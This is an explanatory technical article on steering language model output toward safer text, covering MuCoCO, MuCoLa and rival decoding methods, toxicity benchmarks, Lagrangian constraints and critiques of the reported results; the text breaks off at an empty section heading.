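# Controllable text generation for safer outputs: the work of Yulia Tsvetkov's group

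## Steering a language model's output and measuring the result

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with properties chosen in advance, such as a formal tone, positive sentiment or the absence of abuse. A language model has no built-in setting for these properties. It learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and some of it abusive. One remedy is to train the model again on better text. Another is to leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text.

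Between 2021 and 2023, Yulia Tsvetkov's research group published three methods for steering a language model's output. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuCoCO, which treats writing a sentence as an optimisation problem with constraints. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) developed this into MuCoLa, which draws many different samples under constraints. *SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced a new kind of language model that starts from noise and refines a block of text in many steps. Sachin Kumar did this work as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where Tsvetkov taught before she moved to the University of Washington. Xiaochuang Han worked with her at Washington. Kumar is now an assistant professor at Ohio State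 University, according to his Schmidt Sciences profile, *Sachin Kumar*.

Safety was part of the motive. The MuCoLa paper names toxic and non-factual text among the harms that better control could reduce, and warns that people could use the same control to make text more toxic. The other part was that retraining a large model for each new goal is expensive, and labelled examples are hard to find for every combination of goals, such as text that is formal, positive and faithful to a source.

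*Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm: So What Can We Do About It?* (Kumar, Tsvetkov and three colleagues, 2022) surveys several remedies, including steering a model's output as it writes. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared steering with further training, using GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Without either method, 48 percent of harmless prompts led GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents reduced that to 23 percent. Banning a list of swearwords during writing, a simple form of steering, reduced it only to 43 percent.

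### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Decoding is the procedure that uses these probabilities to produce text. It can pick the most likely token every time, or draw one at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding the least likely tokens. The new token is added to the text, and the model computes logits for the next position. Researchers call this left-to-right process autoregressive.

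Steering also requires a way to tell whether a text has the property. An attribute classifier is a separate model that takes in a text and returns, for instance, a probability of 0.03 that the text is toxic. The crudest way to use one is to generate text freely and discard whatever fails. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this is sound in principle but can be very wasteful in practice. The amount of waste depends on the property. Most of what GPT-2 writes after a harmless prompt is not toxic, so little would have to be discarded. But when Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets and asked for a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence, its success rate was zero.

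### Four left-to-right methods

The methods that Tsvetkov's group reacted to all change the probabilities of the next token, but the change comes from different sources. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the model's stored activations. Before each new token, PPLM adjusts these activations in three to ten small steps to raise the attribute classifier's probability. A second term keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones, because otherwise the text soon drifts into nonsense that scores well. The method is slow, taking 14 seconds per continuation in Gehman and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

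FUDGE needs only the model's output. Yang and Klein train a classifier on the beginnings of texts, labelling each beginning by whether the finished text had the property. As the model writes, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies each one's probability by the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text continuing with that token will have the property, and rescales the results. On the couplets, FUDGE succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a version of GPT-2 that Yang and Klein had fine-tuned for the task.

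In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a second, smaller language model to produce the classifier's estimate. They trained it on texts that begin with a label, so it can predict the next token for either a toxic or a non-toxic text. Comparing the two predictions with Bayes' rule gives, for every candidate token at once, the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. This takes two runs of the small model instead of thousands of runs of a classifier, and GeDi ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM.

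DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, is the simplest to write down. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step DExperts computes

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

and applies softmax. The number α sets the strength; Liu and colleagues used 2.0 for toxicity. Suppose the text so far is "The new neighbours are" and there are only three candidates, with invented logits:

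| Next token | Base logit | Base probability | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 2.0 | 50.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 87.2% |
| loud | 1.0 | 18.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.8% |
| idiots | 1.5 | 30.7% | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.0% |

The insult's probability falls almost to zero, but the relative odds of non-toxic words change too. "Friendly" was 2.7 times as likely as "loud" and is now 7.4 times as likely.

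Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and plain GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 percent of the prompts. GeDi cut this to 22 percent and DExperts to 13 percent or slightly less, depending on the size of the experts. DExperts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training to match GeDi. PPLM, which Liu and colleagues ran on only 1,000 of the prompts because it requires so much computation, barely lowered the rate from 52 percent. Gehman and colleagues, however, found PPLM the most effective method they tested, at 17 percent. The two PPLM results are not easily comparable, because Gehman and colleagues steered a smaller GPT-2 with a different classifier and drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which left fewer chances for a toxic one.

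### The case against working left to right

Kumar and colleagues criticized left-to-right methods in the MuCoCO paper and extended the criticism in the MuCoLa paper. Their first objection is that these methods have to estimate toxicity or formality from the beginning of a text, though both are properties of the whole text. For example, "He is a complete idiot" looks like an insult until the sentence goes on "is what nobody who met him ever said". Han and colleagues stress that an autoregressive model also cannot revise a token once it has written it.

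FUDGE partly addresses this problem. Its classifier estimates how the finished text will turn out. If that estimate were perfect, writing left to right would, by Bayes' rule, give exactly the right distribution of texts. The problem is therefore more the accuracy of the estimate than the order of writing. Yang and Klein acknowledge that their estimate is approximate and that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired property.

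The complaint that these methods typically handle one goal at a time is weaker, because PPLM combined topic with sentiment, and FUDGE produced its couplets by adding the log-probabilities from three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Adding them assumes that the goals are independent given the text. Goals that conflict, such as changing a sentence's style while keeping its meaning, are harder to combine, and MuCoCO uses thresholds to try to handle them.

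A further objection, from Kumar and colleagues, is that by altering the probabilities at every step, such methods stop sampling from the original model and lose fluency. Any method that removes toxic text changes the distribution somehow, so a fairer objection is that these methods change it more than necessary. The example above supports this for "friendly" and "loud", and both GeDi and DExperts raise their correction to a power greater than one to strengthen it. In GeDi's case, this raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to another language model, to more than twice that of GPT-2's own text.

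### The measures

Perplexity measures how poorly a second model, usually GPT-2 XL in these papers, predicts the text. The second model assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the average negative log-probability. A value of 25 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 25 equally likely tokens. Low values usually go with fluent text, but also with dull and repetitive text, so in the MuCoLa paper Kumar and colleagues looked for the value closest to that of unsteered output rather than the lowest one. To detect repetition, researchers divide the number of distinct n-grams (single tokens, pairs or triples) by the length of the text. For example, "good good good good" scores 0.25 on single words because only one of its four words is distinct.

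The usual test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that Gehman and colleagues made by splitting 100,000 sentences from the web in half. The model continues each prompt 25 times, normally for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Perspective is a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. This share can be high even when few continuations are toxic. If each continuation had an independent 3 percent chance of being toxic, 53 percent of prompts would still produce at least one toxic continuation, which is close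 to GPT-2's 52 percent.

For sentiment and style, researchers report accuracy, the share of outputs that a classifier places in the wanted class. A high score from an internal classifier, the one used for steering, may only show that the method exploited its weaknesses. External classifiers are not used for steering, but their results can also differ. In the MuCoLa paper, three of them labeled 91, 83 and 95 percent of the same DExperts outputs as positive.

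Perspective is external to all the methods here but not very independent of them, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published the comments used to train Liu and colleagues' experts and Kumar and colleagues' toxicity classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider pattern circular evaluation. It overstates the link for DExperts by listing it among the methods whose training labels came from Perspective's own scores, since Liu and colleagues describe labels from human annotators.

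### What the toxicity scores miss

Toxicity classifiers too often flag harmless text in African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports this pattern in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier while penalising it for encoding dialect. On one set of tweets, the share of inoffensive African American English that it wrongly marked as offensive fell from 20.9 to 17.7 percent. On another set, the share rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent, but annotators had labelled 97 percent of the African American English in that set as toxic, which left only 49 tweets for measuring any improvement.

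Perspective has the same fault, according to Hartmann and colleagues. This is worse for steering than random error, because a method can improve its toxicity score by making the model write less in that dialect, and neither perplexity nor distinct n-grams would reveal the change.

Perspective's scores also change over time. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, even though the text was the same, because Jigsaw had since retrained the classifier. For one steering method only months old, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24. DExperts, GeDi and PPLM mostly kept their positions relative to one another, so old rankings are more reliable than old scores.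 Comparing new methods against old scores is riskier, and the MuCoLa paper appears to do this. Its figures for GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts match those in the DExperts paper to the last digit, which suggests that Kumar and colleagues copied them instead of rescoring the texts.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to run new checks with it. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline but can't be used to evaluate new text.

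Companies that deploy language models now mostly train the models to avoid harmful output and add separate classifiers to screen users' messages and the model's replies. Among these classifiers, Hartmann and colleagues discuss OpenAI's moderation service and two models that anyone can download, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Both downloadable models take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful.

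## MuCoCO: generation as optimisation under constraints

MuCoCO does not write from left to right. It starts with a draft in which every position could equally well hold any token, then adjusts all the positions together until the text is likely under the language model and also meets a set of constraints. Kumar and colleagues used MuCoCO on tasks that turn an input text x, such as a French sentence, into an output text y. They state the problem as follows:

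minimise −log p(y | x), subject to fᵢ(x, y) ≤ εᵢ for every constraint i

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, so a small value of −log p(y | x) means a likely text. Each f measures how far the text is from some goal, and ε is the threshold that f must not exceed. For formality, f is the negative logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is formal, and ε is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so the constraint holds when that probability is at least 0.5. Every f has to be differentiable, because MuCoCO improves the text by following gradients. It therefore can't use a service such as Perspective, which returns a score but no gradient.

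### Thresholds instead of weights

Kumar and colleagues object to the alternative of minimising a fixed weighted sum of the goals, because the goals have different scales. A classifier's negative log-probability can take any positive value, while a similarity score usually lies between 0 and 1, so similarity may have little effect on the sum. Searching for good weights also tends to take a lot of computation.

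Sometimes no weights produce the desired compromise between two conflicting goals. The best achievable compromises form a curve, the Pareto front, along which improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. Degrave and Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), compare gradient descent on a weighted sum to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane, with the weights setting the tilt. The right tilt can bring the pebble to rest at any point on a convex curve, but if the curve is concave, the pebble always rolls to one end or the other.

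Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which minimising a weighted sum never gives the solution to the constrained problem. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. The weighted version minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which meets the limit but gives cos x its worst value.

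It is hard to check whether text generation behaves like this, because drawing the curve would require solving the problem first. Kumar and colleagues assume the curve is non-convex because neural networks define the goals. In the translation example they plot, every set of weights favoured one loss, and the other did not fall.

Thresholds are also easier to interpret than weights, because "a formality probability of at least 0.5" describes a result, while the effect of a weight of 0.3 is unknown until someone tries it. Ramirez and colleagues tested this by training a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. Weights adjusted automatically during training hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer search might find a fixed weight that works.

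### Multipliers that adjust themselves

MuCoCO gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that changes along with the text. The quantity to optimise becomes

L = −log p(y | x) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ(x, y) − εᵢ)

At every step, MuCoCO changes y to lower L and changes each λ to raise it. The slope of L with respect to λ is f − ε, so a multiplier grows in proportion to the violation and shrinks, though never below zero, when f is less than ε. The idea comes from Platt and Barr's *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), which showed that ordinary descent on both y and λ fails because the solution is a saddle point.

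A toy case with one number shows the mechanism. Minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, starting from x = 3 and λ = 0, with step sizes of 0.1 for x and 0.5 for λ. Both updates use the previous values:

new x = x − 0.1 × (2(x − 3) + λ)

new λ = λ + 0.5 × (x − 1)

| Step | x | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 6.11 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 5.05 |
| Limit | 1 | 4 |

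At first x stays at 3, the best value without the constraint, because λ is still 0. Then λ grows and pushes x down. By the time x falls below 1, λ is too large, so x overshoots to 0.37 before turning back. The swings shrink, and x settles at 1 with λ at 4, because λ has to cancel the slope of (x − 3)², which is −4 at that point. A multiplier therefore stays positive even after its constraint is met if the constraint binds, which here means that x would move if the limit were removed. If the limit had been x ≤ 5, λ would have stayed at 0 throughout.

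On harder problems the swings may never die out. Kumar and colleagues therefore use Platt and Barr's damping, which replaces the weight λ with λ + d(f − ε) when updating the text. The added term raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it as soon as the constraint is met. It is zero at the threshold, so it doesn't move the solution. With d = 1, their value, x in the toy case overshoots only to 0.79. Kumar and colleagues, like Degrave and Korshunova, write that d affects only the speed of convergence. But Platt and Barr prove convergence only when the damping is strong enough and the start is close enough to a solution. MuCoCO also stops after 100 steps whether or not it has converged, so in practice d could change the text it returns.

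### Applying this to text

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but no small change turns "cat" into "dog". MuCoCO therefore represents each position in a sentence as a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1 (a point on the vocabulary simplex). With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token sentence becomes a million adjustable numbers, which start out equal within each position.

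The language model and the classifiers are designed for real tokens, not mixtures. At each step, MuCoCO gives them the most probable token at each position, encoded as a one-hot vector (1 for that token and 0 for all others). Picking the largest probability has no useful gradient, so the algorithm computes the gradient for the one-hot vector and applies it to the probabilities as if the two were the same. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator. Kumar and colleagues tried feeding in the mixtures directly and found that convergence was slow.

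MuCoCO updates token probabilities by exponentiated gradient descent, because an ordinary gradient step could make them negative or stop them from adding up to 1. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(−50 × its gradient), then rescales them to add up to 1. If two tokens are equally probable and the gradient of one is lower by 0.02, a single step makes that token *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. The step size is 50 for the probabilities and 2 for the Lagrange multipliers.

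MuCoCO has to fix the number of positions in advance. It first uses the language model to generate an ordinary output of length L, then runs the whole optimisation for each of the 11 lengths from L − 5 to L + 5. Among the texts that satisfy every constraint, it returns the one with the highest probability under the language model. If none does, it returns the most probable text anyway. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation can get stuck where constraints are unmet. Because the output may miss a threshold, someone using MuCoCO for safety would need a separate check on the final text.

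### Satisfying the classifier with bad text

Researchers also use gradients to build adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier, and MuCoCO can produce these by accident. In early experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that the text quickly satisfied the constraints but read badly.

To address this, MuCoCO tightens the thresholds gradually. The formality threshold starts at 10, which a text meets even if the classifier gives it a 0.005 percent chance of being formal. For the first 40 steps, the constraints are loose enough that only the language model's likelihood matters. The thresholds fall linearly to their final values between steps 40 and 80 and stay there for the last 20 steps. As a result, the text is already fluent when the classifier starts to change it.

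Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Kumar and colleagues tested different formality thresholds on a sentence in which someone's ex looked like King Kong. At 0.5, the ex "looks similar to King Kong". At 0.9, the ex "possesses the qualities of King Kong approximately". When they also tightened the similarity threshold, the sentence became ungrammatical. The classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so raising the threshold to 0.9 mostly adds words that are typical of formal text. This weakens the case for thresholds, because a threshold is only as meaningful as the function it limits.

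### Tests on formality and meaning

In the first experiment, MuCoCO made 1,312 informal sentences formal. The underlying system, STRAP, uses a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. STRAP first paraphrases a sentence, which removes much of its style, and then rewrites the paraphrase formally. Meaning can get lost because the second stage never receives the original. Kumar and colleagues added two constraints that compare the output with the original, one on the meaning of the whole sentence and one on its individual words.

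| Method | Constraints | Fluent | Formal | Similarity to input | Similarity to human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | none | 91% | 78% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| FUDGE | formality | 90% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MuCoCO | formality | 89% | 93% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MuCoCO | both similarity constraints | 92% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MuCoCO | all three | 93% | 92% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With only the formality constraint, MuCoCO gained 15 percentage points over STRAP, but its outputs were less similar to the input. With all three constraints, it kept nearly all of that gain and matched FUDGE on similarity to the input. The similarity scores in the table come from a model that was not used for steering. The formality scores are less independent, since Kumar and colleagues trained the internal and external classifiers on the same corpus.

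Surprisingly, the outputs in the row with only similarity constraints were formal more often than FUDGE's, even though that row has no formality constraint. Staying closer to the original may have helped, or the optimisation and the search over lengths may have favoured formal text anyway. We can't tell from the table, because Kumar and colleagues did not run MuCoCO without constraints. They left out that run because earlier work had found such optimisation similar to ordinary decoding.

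The second experiment translated 1,360 French film and television subtitles into English. The baseline was beam search, which here kept the five most likely partial translations at each step. It scored 0 percent for formality because Kumar and colleagues kept only sentences whose beam-search translations a classifier had labelled informal. FUDGE raised formality to 6 percent and MuCoCO to 30 percent, or 23 percent with an added constraint on similarity to the French. Even 30 percent is low for a method that aims for a formality probability of 0.5 in every sentence. Either the optimisation often missed its target or the internal and external classifiers disagreed.

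BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 42.1 for beam search to 37.5 with the formality constraint alone and 39.8 with both the formality and similarity constraints. Part of that drop is harmless, since changing "gonna" to "going to" lowers the overlap without changing the meaning. BERTScore, which compares meanings more than wording, was slightly higher with both constraints (0.935) than for beam search (0.932). But the formality constraint alone sometimes lost meaning too. For a line about getting people out in a few minutes, it produced "We will get them out of here", omitting the few minutes. Adding the similarity constraint restored that detail.

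Two annotators also compared beam search with MuCoCO under both constraints on 100 sentences and agreed on 79. Kumar and colleagues report that the annotators favoured MuCoCO in 37 percent of cases and beam search in 18 percent, and rated the two equal in 21 percent. These shares add up to 76 percent, but they should add up to 100 if they are shares of the agreed pairs, or 79 if they are shares of all 100 sentences. The missing cases may be those where the annotators chose the form's option that neither translation was both faithful and formal. By the wording of that form, the annotators found beam search's translation faithful and formal in the 39 percent of cases where they favoured it or rated the two equal, though the classifier had labelled all of those translations informal. The comparison favours MuCoCO, but the formality percentages depend heavily on whether the annotators or the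 classifier judge the translations.

Kumar and colleagues also rewrote restaurant reviews to vary the writer's apparent age, the formality and the strength of the sentiment, but gave only examples. They avoided turning bad reviews into good ones, because no text can reverse a review's verdict and keep its meaning. Multipliers cannot resolve such a contradiction and, as Platt and Barr had noted, keep growing.

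They did not test toxicity, and they acknowledge that no existing method, including MuCoCO, yet reduces it sufficiently.

### Cost and later work

On one graphics card, MuCoCO took about 90 minutes for roughly 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and 2 to 5 for beam search. Larger batches would speed it up, given enough memory. The language model and every constraint model must also share a vocabulary, since they all receive the same one-hot vectors. For the translation experiment, Kumar and colleagues had to replace the classifier's input layer and retrain it. They suggested optimising token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a model) and adding random sampling, and MuCoLa does both. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) counts MuCoCO among the earliest methods of its kind.

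*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Lagrange multipliers but avoids gradient descent on the text. The language model writes several complete answers, and the method returns the one with the highest score, which is helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness, as rated by two separate models. λ is set once, using a small set of prompts, to keep average harmfulness within a chosen limit, though an individual answer can still exceed it. A single fixed λ is enough because the theory optimises a probability distribution over answers, which makes the problem convex. Of the tested methods that leave the model unchanged, this one gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it came close to fine-tuning.

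*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Tomasi, Moor and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the multiplier during generation. Its models start with every token masked and reveal the text over many steps, in any order. If the target is at least ten words about the ocean, the method raises the logits of such words by the multiplier λ, which grows while the text is behind the target and shrinks once it is ahead. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary sampling. But the constraint has to be a sum of contributions from individual tokens, which rules out a toxicity classifier that scores a whole sentence.

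## MuCoLa: sampling under constraints, tested on toxicity and sentiment

MuCoCO searches for the single best text, and starting it from a different point adds little variety. A writing assistant that offers several suggestions needs varied texts, and so does a toxicity test that requires 25 continuations of every prompt. MuCoLa is therefore designed to sample texts, so that likelier ones come up more often but not every time. Kumar and colleagues kept the quantity L from MuCoCO, which combines the language model's probability P with the constraints and their multipliers, and used it as an energy function E. E scores the whole text and is low when the text is a likely continuation of the prompt and satisfies the constraints.

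### Gradient, noise and projection

MuCoLa represents each token by its embedding, which has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large. MuCoCO's list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary would have 50,257, so MuCoLa adjusts about 39 times fewer numbers per token. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Kumar and colleagues could generate 500 tokens under one classifier constraint with embeddings, but only 20 with vocabulary-sized vectors. Those 20 vectors hold about a million numbers, which take up only about 4 megabytes, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere in the computation.

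MuCoLa starts with random tokens and repeats this update up to 250 times:

new embeddings = real embeddings nearest to (old embeddings − η × gradient of E + √(2ηβ) × random noise)

MuCoLa uses Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps. The gradient step, of size η, lowers the energy, while the noise lets different runs end in different texts. The strength of the noise depends on β, which falls from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps and then stays there, so the text changes widely at first and settles later. Kumar and colleagues credit the noise for the variety between runs because diversity hardly changed when they replaced the random starting tokens with zeros or with GPT-2's own output.

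MuCoLa projects to the nearest real embedding because a gradient step usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The language model and the classifier can still score such a point, but the scores mean little. In early experiments without projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled. But projection returns a small step to the token it started from. When the text stops changing, MuCoLa therefore raises the step size over 40 steps, and it stops early if the text still doesn't change. The classifier also has to use the language model's embeddings, so Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier with GPT-2 Large's embedding table built in.

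Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had applied Langevin dynamics to text a few months earlier, in *COLD Decoding*. COLD adds the noise to logits, so it needs a vocabulary-sized vector for every position, and it combines the goals in a sum with fixed weights. During the run, each position holds a mixture of tokens. Picking the top token at each position could give clumsy text, so COLD turns the mixtures into words from left to right. At each position, it picks from the language model's most likely next tokens the one with the highest logit in its sample. Qin and colleagues tested COLD on required keywords and on filling in or rewriting parts of stories, but not on toxicity.

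### The toxicity test

Kumar and colleagues repeated the DExperts test, with the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. They required their classifier's toxicity probability to stay below 0.01.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
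| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 12.97 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |

MuCoLa produced a toxic continuation for fewer prompts than DExperts, but its average maximum toxicity was slightly higher. If continuations were independent, 0.088 would mean that about 0.4 percent of them were toxic, compared with about 3 percent for GPT-2. MuCoLa's lead over DExperts is small enough that the drop in Perspective's scores over time could explain it, since the DExperts scores were probably older.

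Three human annotators compared MuCoLa with DExperts on two continuations for each of 200 prompts and saw almost no difference. They judged MuCoLa better on toxicity in 8.5 percent of cases and DExperts in 9.5 percent, and rated the rest equal. MuCoLa was better at staying on topic in 22.5 percent of cases and DExperts in 19 percent, and the two were level on fluency.

Kumar and colleagues also claim that MuCoLa's perplexity is the closest to that of unsteered text. Their table gives GPT-2's perplexity as 25.45, but its caption gives 38.6, and the copy in the US National Science Foundation's repository has the same mismatch. The claim holds if 25.45 is correct, but if 38.6 is, DExperts is closest by a wide margin. The lower figure is probably right because it matches the DExperts paper, while 38.6 is GPT-2's perplexity in the sentiment test and may have been put in the caption by mistake.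 Even with the lower figure, further training came nearly as close as MuCoLa.

On a sample of 100 prompts, Kumar and colleagues varied the threshold:

| Highest toxicity probability allowed | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.268 | 32.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.352 | 0.200 | 33.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.158 | 31.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.302 | 0.094 | 28.8 |

Stricter thresholds reduced toxicity without raising perplexity, which supports the claim that MuCoLa can control text without giving up fluency. Diversity fell only slightly. But the threshold limits the internal classifier's estimate of toxicity, and even with a threshold of 0.01, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 9 percent of the prompts.

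### Sentiment, keywords and conflicts

For the sentiment test, MuCoLa had to continue 15 prompts positively, with 20 samples per prompt at each of three lengths. Kumar and colleagues trained one steering classifier on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and another on Yelp reviews. Three outside classifiers, trained on film reviews, on Yelp reviews and on a mixture of 15 datasets, judged the results. These are the figures for 20 tokens:

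| Method | Steering data | Positive (film) | Positive (Yelp) | Positive (mixed) | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 46.7% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 38.6 | 0.88 |
| GeDi | film | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 268.7 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | film | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 55.4 | 0.87 |
| MuCoLa | film | 84.6% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa | Yelp | 83.0% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 32.2 | 0.80 |
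| MuCoLa | both | 93.7% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 28.9 | 0.74 |

When steered only by a classifier trained on film reviews, MuCoLa did worse than DExperts on all three evaluation classifiers. It did better than DExperts only when it used both steering classifiers, which gave it more training data than DExperts had. The second classifier also made up for a drop in accuracy across domains, since text steered with film reviews alone scored 7 points lower on the Yelp classifier than on the film one. GeDi was the most accurate, but its perplexity was about seven times GPT-2's.

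MuCoLa's accuracy came with a loss of diversity, which grew with output length. At 50 tokens with the film classifier, the score for distinct word pairs was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for GPT-2. One continuation of "Once upon a time" consisted mostly of the narrator repeating that he was a big fan of *The Big Lebowski*. The results for both classifiers at 50 tokens are doubtful, because all three accuracies and the perplexity are identical to those for 12 tokens, which looks like a copying error.

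In a separate test where each output had to include four or five given words, 99.7 percent of MuCoLa's outputs contained all of them, compared with 94.5 percent for COLD.

Combining constraints worked much less well when they conflicted. When Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a word that usually appears in negative text, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90 percent of the time. They attribute the failures to the constraints being mostly incompatible. But people write such sentences easily ("The awful headache has finally gone"), so the classifiers or the search must also contribute to the failures.

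MuCoLa is also 15 to 20 times slower than left-to-right generation, because every update runs the models forwards and backwards.

### Are the outputs true samples?

A correct sampler would produce the texts that meet the constraints with the same relative frequencies as the language model. If GPT-2 writes one acceptable text twice as often as another, MuCoLa should too. Kumar and colleagues argue that it does, because the multipliers fall to zero once the constraints are met, leaving only −log P in the energy.

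This argument fails when a constraint binds, because the multiplier then has to stay above zero to keep the text from violating the constraint, as in the toy case for MuCoCO. This is probably common for sentiment, since only about half of GPT-2's unsteered continuations are positive. Even if the multiplier did reach zero, the noise could carry the text back across the threshold, and the multiplier would then rise again. The usual guarantee for Langevin dynamics assumes a fixed energy, but MuCoLa's energy changes whenever the multipliers do, normally every 20 steps.

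The noise is also too weak for true sampling. In the standard continuous setting, with small steps and no projection, this update draws texts in proportion to exp(−E/β). With the multipliers at zero, that equals P raised to the power 1/β, which is P itself only when β is 1. MuCoLa ends with β at 0.05, which gives P to the power of 20, so a text twice as likely as another would come up about a million times as often. Projection makes the real behaviour harder to calculate, but a shift toward likelier text fits the sentiment results, where MuCoLa's perplexity was below GPT-2's and long texts repeated themselves. Kumar and colleagues attribute the repetition to language models giving repetitive text a high probability, and weak noise would make the repetition worse.

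The way MuCoLa chooses its output moves it further from true sampling. If a run doesn't settle early, MuCoLa returns the most likely text among those that came up at least five times. If no text did, it restarts, and if the restarts also fail, it returns ordinary GPT-2 output, even if that output violates the constraints. Kumar and colleagues present this fallback as a way to avoid half-finished text, but it matters for safety because the hardest prompts can get unsteered output.

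One could get true samples by letting GPT-2 write freely and discarding texts that break the threshold. GPT-2 could write 15 to 20 continuations in the time MuCoLa takes to write one, so this would be at least as fast unless the classifier rejected more than about 19 in 20. Kumar and colleagues did not include this comparison. It would have been a demanding one for toxicity, because few of GPT-2's texts would break the threshold.

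### A correction for the sampler

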